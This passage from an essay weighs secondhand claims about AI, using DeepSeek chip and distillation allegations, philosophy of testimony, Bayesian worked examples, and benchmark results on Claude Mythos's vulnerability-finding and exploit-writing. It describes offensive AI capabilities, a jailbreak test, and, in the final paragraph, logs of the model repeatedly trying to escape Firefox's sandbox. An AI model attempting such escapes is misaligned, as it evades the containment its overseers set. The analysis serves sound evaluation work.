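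A government can't publish everything, so it has to select. The evidence it selects may be true, but the public doesn't know what was left out. Briefing a politician doesn't guarantee a more balanced public debate, either. Kennedy received a detailed briefing on the missile gap in the middle of the 1960 campaign, when he was attacking the government over it. Day's *Of myths and missiles* suggests that historians compare his speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned them down.

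The two cases suggest that deferring to an official is safer when the official observed something directly than when the official is passing on a forecast or someone else's account, and that it helps a great deal to know which is happening. Neither case is a reason to assume that officials are wrong.

### How DeepSeek trained its models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, shook stock markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so people in Washington wanted to know how DeepSeek had built its models.

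DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, described a training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the export rules. The report put the cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In a later paper in *Nature*, the company denied deliberately training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models but acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained answers generated by those models. Outsiders can download and test DeepSeek's models but cannot inspect its training records, so its account is also unverified.

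American officials and executives mainly alleged that DeepSeek had used banned chips and that it had copied American models. The chip allegation dates from January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had Nvidia's H100 chips, which the export rules barred from China. That month, Howard Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing for Commerce Secretary that the company had found ways around the controls. A US official repeated the allegation to Reuters in June. In December The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips of a newer type, Blackwell, to develop its next model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays the claim that smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed them, waited for an inspection, then took them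 apart and shipped them to China.

In February 2026 an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the chips were "likely" at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters twice called the official's statement "confirmation", but the official would not say how the government knew, so the claim remained unverified. Brandsit's *DeepSeek has broken the embargo* repeated the claim without "likely" and presented the location as fact.

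On the Admiralty scale, a newspaper reader would have to give the official an F, having no record to judge. Reuters knew the official's name and might have given a better grade. The content is perhaps a 3, or a 2 if The Information's sources were independent of the official, but nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell whether they were.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and, according to Virginia Business, said the company planned to claim it had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei. These predictions make the allegation hard to test, because DeepSeek would also credit Huawei's chips if it had really used them. Customs records or an inspection of the data centre would be much better evidence.

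A January 2026 letter from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was easier to check. He wrote under his own name and cited documents that the committee had obtained from Nvidia, as Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The documents described technical help that let DeepSeek get more out of its H800 chips for R1, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar was criticizing Nvidia, but the help he cited also fits DeepSeek's published account of which chips it used.

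### The distillation claims

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had distilled their models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, but that total covers several Chinese companies, not just DeepSeek.

The government then took up the charge in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint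 advisory that accused six companies, including those three.

This is better evidence than the official's remark about chips. American developers can see the requests that reach their models, so they observed part of the activity directly. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, and developers can compare those details with their own logs. But DeepSeek's American competitors stand to gain from restrictions on it, and linking a disguised account to a particular company takes some inference. It is unclear how much the agencies knew beyond what the developers had told them. If the memo, the cable and the advisory all drew on the developers' logs, they add little to one another.

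Some parts of the advisory are better supported than others. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. A developer could count the tokens, and "likely" marks the government's awareness as a judgement. But the agencies also wrote, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes, that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Logs of requests can't establish that, because only the companies' training records would show how much the answers improved their models.

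### What the government's tests measured

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick, by then Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates".

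CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek on a public set of science questions, but V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. On a private software test, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst.

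CAISI also found that V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. This finding is more credible because it did not help the department's case for American AI. But none of these tests could show how DeepSeek trained its models, because a model could get the same score whether it was trained on smuggled chips, legal chips or another model's answers.

### How the claims entered the debate on chip controls

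President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but disputes over conditions were still holding up deliveries when the Blackwell allegation appeared. Supporters of tighter controls immediately cited the allegation. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it "shows why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous". He argued that Chinese companies that broke the existing rules would also break a promise not to help the military. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, argued that smuggling showed how short of chips China was, so H200s would be "a lifeline".

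Both arguments treated an anonymous allegation as fact. Large-scale smuggling, if it happened, would suggest that demand is strong, as Khan argued, but also that chips are getting past the controls. It also wouldn't refute the argument of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia that selling American chips makes Chinese companies such as Huawei less determined to catch up. The official who made the allegation would not say whether it would affect DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s.

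The distillation claims are even less closely connected to chips. A company needs access to an American model to copy it, so the September advisory told developers to detect suspicious requests, change how their models respond and share intelligence with one another. But Defense One linked the advisory to advocacy groups' requests for stronger action against Chinese chip imports. Those groups could argue that fewer chips would leave Chinese companies less able to train on what they copied. An opponent could reply that a company short of chips has more reason to copy.

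## How far a secondhand report should change one's mind

Almost everyone who heard that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips, or that Mythos had broken into classified systems, had only somebody else's word for it. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. The term covers a stranger's directions as well as a witness's statement in court, and people learn much of what they know about history, science and politics this way.

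### Hume on unlikely stories

In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, the philosopher David Hume argued that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. He added that experience also teaches them to be careful, for example when witnesses contradict each other, are few, or have an interest in what they affirm. The essay opens with the clergyman John Tillotson's argument that evidence weakens as it passes from eyewitnesses to their disciples. Warner was in the position of a disciple because he was repeating what Rudd had told him.

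Hume added that an unusual event needs better testimony than a common one, because the listener's past experience counts against it. He wrote that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask which was less likely, that it had happened or that the speaker was lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely one.

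Richard Price, one of Hume's critics, thought that how unlikely an event is should make no difference to whether we believe a report of it. In his view, if a witness is wrong one time in ten, anything the witness reports is 90% likely to be true. *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) discusses examples that suggest Hume and Price were each right about some cases.

Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, and a test for it is wrong one time in a thousand. Among a billion people, the test correctly identifies nearly all of the 1,000 who are ill, but it also gives a positive result for about a million who are healthy. Only about one positive result in a thousand is correct, as Hume would have expected.

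Another example is a lottery with 1,000 tickets, reported by a newspaper that prints the wrong winning number 1% of the time. If the paper reports that ticket 537 won, the report is 99% likely to be true, as Price would have said. The chance that 537 won and the paper got it right is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099. The chance that 537 lost and the paper printed it by mistake is 0.999 × 0.01 × 1/999, or 0.00001, because a misprint could show any of 999 wrong numbers. By Hume's maxim, the holder of ticket 537 should not believe the report, because a misprint (1%) is more likely than a win (0.1%). But that 1% includes misprints that show other numbers.

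Millican concludes that the listener should compare how likely the event is with how likely a false report of that same event is, rather than with the likelihood of error in general. For Warner's statement, this means estimating how often a senator would say that a model "broke into" classified systems when it hadn't. Such a false report is much more likely than a misprint of one particular number, because several different misunderstandings of a briefing would all lead a senator to say "broke into". Hume noticed a similar bias in gossip. He wrote that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and like to pass on marvellous stories even if they don't believe them.

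### Whether testimony needs outside support

Hume's view is an early form of reductionism, which holds that a listener needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two versions. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people generally tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to know this. A listener might check Alice's claim by asking Bill, but then need Carly to vouch for Bill. Local reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, avoid this problem by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

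Coady and, two centuries earlier, Thomas Reid took the opposite view, that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. This explains why a tourist can reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel, and why a three-year-old can learn from a parent without first checking the parent's record. (Fricker makes an exception for young children.) Critics reply that this view makes people gullible. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

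Reid and Coady would have let a listener believe Warner's statement of 11 June for the time being. Fricker would have asked for evidence that Warner passes on technical briefings accurately, which few listeners had because they never see the briefings. Even under Reid's generous rule, a listener had to trust Warner, Rudd, and Warner's understanding of what Rudd meant. Once AP's official had given a milder account, every listener had a reason to doubt the statement.

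### Choosing between speakers who disagree

A general right to believe what people say doesn't help when two people contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming one, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use. The list works fairly well for choosing between Warner and AP's official, although Warner is not a security expert.

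| Kind of evidence | Warner | AP's official |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One sentence, with no method | Separates finding flaws from exploiting them, but gives few details |
| Agreement from others | Many outlets, which mostly repeat him | Another anonymous official, who also described an authorised test |
| Credentials | Vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee | Unknown |
| Interests | Wanted mandatory testing | Worked for a government that benefits from a milder story |
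| Track record | Public, but not for classified briefings | Unknown |

The official's distinction between finding and exploiting is a small sign of expertise. Goldman says a novice may favour a speaker who answers an opponent's points when the opponent has no reply, but warns that a polished manner can be mistaken for knowledge. It counts in Warner's favour that he spoke under his own name and would be embarrassed if he were wrong.

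How far a report should change one's mind can depend heavily on its source's interests. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader should expect favourable results from company-sponsored studies, whatever the reason for the gap. It doesn't prove that those studies were wrong, since companies may choose to study more promising drugs.

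Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Outsiders can rarely check claims about secret tests this way. People could eventually check the missile gap forecasts, but far too late to help anyone judge them in 1958.

Goldman also gives the example of someone in a parked car who listens, eyes closed, to a person nearby describing the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. A reader who learns that Warner did not see the test should also lose some confidence, but less, because Warner had probably heard from someone who knew about it.

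### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much confidence to gain or lose. It starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before hearing the evidence. The rule then compares how likely the evidence would be under each rival hypothesis. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

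The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If $H_1$ starts out half as likely as $H_2$, and the evidence is six times as likely under $H_1$, then $H_1$ ends up three times as likely as $H_2$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that people with different priors can often still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and that scientists design experiments to make this agreement easy. Both the priors and the likelihoods have to be rough judgements when the evidence is a senator's remark rather than a designed experiment.

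### Four readings of Warner's sentence

Warner's sentence could have come from at least four different events:

- **Outside break-in:** Mythos broke in alone from outside the networks.
- **Assisted break-in:** testers who already had inside access used Mythos to break in quickly.
- **Flaws only:** Mythos found flaws quickly, but nobody exploited them.
- **Nothing notable:** the test produced no striking result.

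All the figures in the next table are illustrative. The "chance" columns give the probability of hearing each statement if that reading is true.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of Warner's sentence | After Warner | Chance of the official's account | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside break-in | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Assisted break-in | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Flaws only | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
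| Nothing notable | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

The outside break-in has a very low starting probability because classified networks normally have no connection to the internet. "Flaws only" has the highest because Anthropic had already reported thousands of flaws in ordinary software. Warner's sentence fits either kind of break-in well. If Mythos only found flaws, he or Rudd must have turned "found" into "broke into", which is an easy mistake but not a certain one. If nothing notable happened, somebody must have invented almost the whole story.

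The updated probability of a reading is its prior times the chance of Warner's sentence if that reading is true, divided by the sum of those products for all four readings. For the assisted break-in, the product is 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112, and dividing it by the sum, 0.2095, gives about 0.53. The updated probabilities then serve as the priors for the official's account.

Warner's sentence raises the probability of a break-in of either kind from 30% to 59%, and the official's account then lowers it to 41%. The probability of an outside break-in, which is how many people online understood the story, never rises above 6% and ends below 1%. The probability that Mythos sped up the testers' work, either by finding flaws or by helping them break in, rises from 83% to 93% and then to 99%. On these figures, dismissing the story as hype would have been about as wrong as taking it literally.

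The official's interest in a milder story also matters. In the table, the official is twice as likely to give this account if Mythos only found flaws as if it assisted a break-in. A more suspicious reader might think the government would have said much the same in either case. If the chances in the column for the official's account were 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, an assisted break-in would still be more likely than "flaws only", by 51% to 44%.

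### Why a copy adds nothing

Suppose a website repeats Warner's sentence. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule when this should change a reader's mind. If $W$ is Warner's sentence and $C$ is the copy, the likelihood ratio for the two together is

$$\frac{P(W \mid H_1)}{P(W \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(C \mid W, H_1)}{P(C \mid W, H_2)}.$$

If the site repeats 80% of such quotations whatever happened in the test, the second fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the copy gives no further reason to change one's mind. The same is true at any other rate, provided the site is as likely to repeat Warner when he is wrong as when he is right.

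Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can cause large errors. If a reader heard Warner's sentence from ten outlets and treated them as ten independent witnesses, the probability of the outside break-in would rise from 2% to about 80%. It would overtake that of the assisted break-in because the sentence fits the outside break-in slightly better, and the reader would have counted that small advantage ten times. Similarly, the two anonymous officials may be the same person, so the worked example includes only one of them.

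In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold, and that this matters for how people should treat rumours. Some people are good at choosing which stories to repeat. If an editor ignores senators who often garble briefings, the decision to quote Warner gives readers some evidence that he doesn't. But that editor is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones, so the second fraction is above 1 and Goldman's formula still gives the right answer. An account that reposts any alarming story about AI gives readers no evidence about whether its sources are reliable.

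### Whether extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

In 1979, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea is much older. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces it through the mathematician Laplace back to Hume and other writers on miracles.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the maxim means that a claim with a low prior needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio. The outside break-in starts at odds of 1 to 49, so it needs a ratio of 49 to become as likely as not. Warner's sentence is only about three times as likely if that reading is true as if it is false, so the maxim is right in this case.

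However, strong evidence can look ordinary. In the lottery example, an ordinary results page in a slightly careless newspaper provides a likelihood ratio of nearly 99,000 for ticket 537. The blog post *Weak Evidence is Common* limits this point to questions such as a person's name, where most sources are honest and any particular answer is unlikely in advance. It is harder to establish what happened in a classified test, and the people who know have reasons to slant their accounts.

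The maxim also leaves "extraordinary" undefined. Deming argues that a claim is extraordinary only if a great deal of evidence contradicts that exact claim, however new or surprising it is. Millions of people had seen stones fall before anyone built an aeroplane, but this was not evidence that aeroplanes couldn't fly, because stones don't have engines or wings. The failures of older AI models are similarly weak evidence that a new one will fail.

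Taken literally, Deming's rule is too lenient. He says that past failures count only if the conditions were identical, so changing one part of an experiment would make its earlier failures irrelevant. Every frontier model differs from the last, so on that view no claim about a new one could be extraordinary. It makes more sense to give results from older models some weight, but less the more the new model differs from them.

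Past expectations about what AI can do have become poor guides because the field is changing fast. Hume wrote about an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost because he had never seen water freeze. Hume thought the prince had "reasoned justly" from his experience of a warm climate, but the prince was still wrong. Somebody who judged AI's mathematical ability by OpenAI's mistaken claim of October 2025 about Erdős problems would have been in the same position seven months later, when outside mathematicians supported the company's new Erdős result.

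Fast progress raises the prior for the assisted break-in more than for the outside break-in. The outside break-in is unlikely mainly because the networks are isolated, and a more capable model would still need some way to reach them. The assisted break-in may not have been extraordinary by June 2026. AP reported that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government that month that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". The specialists wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to make Mythos sound unexceptional, but they didn't need to call it "quite good" to do so.

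Progress in AI doesn't make people better at passing on what they hear. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in an online comment that the problem with extreme claims lies with the people who make them, because people who are fooling themselves make more such claims than people who aren't. This reason for doubt applies to Warner's sentence however good the models become.

### Made-up numbers, vague words and comparison classes

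One objection to the worked example is that nobody measured its figures, so its results only look precise. One reply is to repeat the calculation with other priors and see which conclusions still hold. In the next table, the sceptic gives a 50% prior probability that nothing notable happened, while the believer gives the outside break-in a prior probability of 20%. Both use the likelihoods from the worked example.

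| Reading | Worked example | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside break-in | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| Assisted break-in | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Flaws only | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.72 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| Nothing notable | 0.15 → under 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.02 | 0.05 → under 0.01 |

All three readers doubt both the outside break-in and the idea that nothing notable happened. They still disagree about whether anyone broke in, so a reader shouldn't take the 40% and 59% in the worked example very seriously. New evidence would normally bring their views closer together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem on which false hypotheses very probably lose almost all their support as evidence accumulates. More copies of Warner's sentence would not help, because they add no new evidence.

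Leaving out a possible reading can also distort the answer. AP's official did not rule out that the testers exploited the flaws after more than a few hours, which none of the four readings covers. Suppose this slower break-in takes 0.20 of the 0.55 prior for "flaws only". If the chance of Warner's sentence is 0.25 under the new reading, and the chance of the official's account is still 0.7, the final probability of a break-in at any speed rises from 41% to about 67%. Part of the increase comes from raising the total prior for break-ins from 30% to 50%, but omitting the slower break-in had given it a prior of zero.

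Vague wording also weakens a report as evidence. Warner didn't specify what "broke into" and "almost all" meant, so his statement fits many possible events and gives little evidence about which one happened. Specific test conditions would have made it stronger evidence, because a misunderstanding would be unlikely to produce those details. They would also have made it easier to refute.

A prior usually comes from a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class, and Warner's statement belongs to several. It is a dramatic AI story from someone who didn't see the event, like the accounts of the drone that "killed" its operator and the chatbot that "taught itself" chemistry, both of which were wrong in important ways. It is also a report that a frontier model of 2026 did something difficult, and several such reports have held up well. No rule determines which class to use, so someone who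 wants a particular answer can choose the class that gives it.

Estimating the prior and the likelihood separately removes much of the conflict. The prior concerns what a model could probably do in June 2026, and the best comparison is with the results of recent models. The likelihood depends on how often people garble such results. The drone and chatbot stories are evidence of such garbling, but they are a poor sample because both became famous partly for being wrong, and nobody has counted the briefings that politicians passed on correctly.

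## Comparing a capability claim with test results

Test results from recent models are the best public guide to what Mythos could do in June 2026, but only for abilities that the tests measured. To check a claim against its test, readers can ask the three questions that Stanford HAI recommended in its policy brief of 24 September 2025: what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

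The Stanford researchers apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Stanford HAI judges that a high score mostly supports the narrow claim that the model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. To claim that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general, a developer should also test fields such as medicine and engineering and include open-ended questions. Some developers have used high scores to claim "graduate-level reasoning", but GPQA hardly supports that claim, which would also need tests from outside science, such as logic puzzles.

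Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. The same GPQA score can be good evidence about a model's ability to answer multiple-choice chemistry questions and poor evidence about its ability to reason, so calling a test valid makes little sense without saying for what. The brief covers five types of validity. The examples in the last column are invented.

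| Type | Question | How a hacking test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It includes websites but no operating systems |
| Criterion | Do its scores agree with an established measure? | Models that do well on it do badly in respected hacking contests |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended ability? | The model remembers a published solution |
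| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | The test network has no defenders |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A regulator clears a dangerous model because it scored badly |

A developer who cited GPQA to claim "graduate-level reasoning" may have been right, but on poor evidence. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 are much better evidence of reasoning than any GPQA score.

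### How a test can understate a model

The same three questions apply to a claim that a model can't do something. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning the testers did not get the model's best performance. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but the original 5% score was not evidence of that.

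The number of attempts also matters. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. The 83% figure is relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 30% figure if the first failure would set off an alarm.

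### What Anthropic claimed in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical case for Anthropic's announcement of 7 April. It said that Mythos Preview, when a user told it to, could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

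For the test, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial findings.

The researchers' best-documented example is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing server. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no human help after the initial request. The flaw is now public, so outsiders can check it. The researchers also reported that, even after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model could not exploit any of the kernel's flaws remotely, though it could take over a machine from an ordinary user's account.

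Readers had to trust Anthropic for most of the rest, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Security contractors hired by the company reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic based its estimate of thousands of serious flaws partly on that sample.

### The UK institute's tests

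The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's summary. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

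Because such challenges test separate skills, AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

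AISI gave Mythos Preview access to a test network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for triggering alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. In April, AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results make it more believable that Mythos helped testers who were already inside classified networks, but they don't show how it would do against those networks' defences.

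The April results may also understate the model's capabilities. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the test did not measure what it could do with industrial equipment.

AISI also seems to have tested a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners received. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one released to partners in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.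 Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even if the earlier and newer versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as the one between their scores of 3 and 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before.

### The Firefox exploits

Anthropic compared how often two of its models turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts and that Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

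According to Anthropic's model card, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and made five attempts from each, 250 in all. It succeeded in 72.4% of them, but almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crashes the model started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, and *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the charts, lists the new success rate as 4.4%.

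The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which stops an attacker who has taken over one part of Firefox from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues say so in a footnote, but later write that all the exploits they discuss worked with every defence switched on. A reader who missed the footnote could easily think this included the 181.

Critics were right that "181 exploits" sounds like 181 ways into Firefox, when the result was closer to two ways into an undefended part of it. However, Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs and could use only one of them, unreliably. Choosing the most promising bug is also part of an attacker's job. Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, but little evidence that it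 could take over a real user's browser.

Later benchmarks filled part of that gap. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which academic researchers built from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. With the V8 sandbox switched on, Mythos Preview got the engine to run an attacker's code for 21 of the flaws. No other model did this for any of the flaws in the same set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the academic researchers checked the transcripts.

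Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a larger academic benchmark, the model exploited 157 of 898 flaws (17%) in the intended way within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so the model succeeded on about 27% of those.

### What small models could recognise

Another criticism concerned finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the 17-year-old flaw, with some explanation of where the function's data came from. All eight recognised the flaw. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort's company, AISLE, stood to gain from this result because it has its own system for finding flaws and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

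Readers objected that Mythos had searched a whole operating system, whereas the small models only had to examine the relevant code. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

At a reader's suggestion, Fort then gave six of the models the function as it was before and after FreeBSD repaired it, running each version three times per model. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A report of a flaw was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the old code as on the repaired code. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time.

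AISLE's *System Over Model* answers part of the objection. AISLE's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw using equally small models and no hand-picked code, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs. But the FreeBSD flaw was already public, so AISLE knew which of the scanner's reports to take seriously. Fort also acknowledged that the original experiments did not show an open model finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

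Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Epoch AI was less certain. From about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It found no comparable evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Partners found many more flaws after April, but Anthropic had given them up to $100 million in credits to look, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

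Mythos Preview added little when it was tried on curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners. It found one low-severity vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one. Epoch AI also notes that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than people expect from such tools, which saves maintainers a lot of work.

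### Counting real flaws

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided the best evidence that the flaws were real, because it had to repair them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the model with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

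The increase came from both Mythos and the much better software Mozilla had built for directing AI models and testing their findings. Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 to find many flaws. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error "high severity" without trying to exploit them, and an attacker usually needs several such bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla's logs recorded the model repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by a route the company had already closed.

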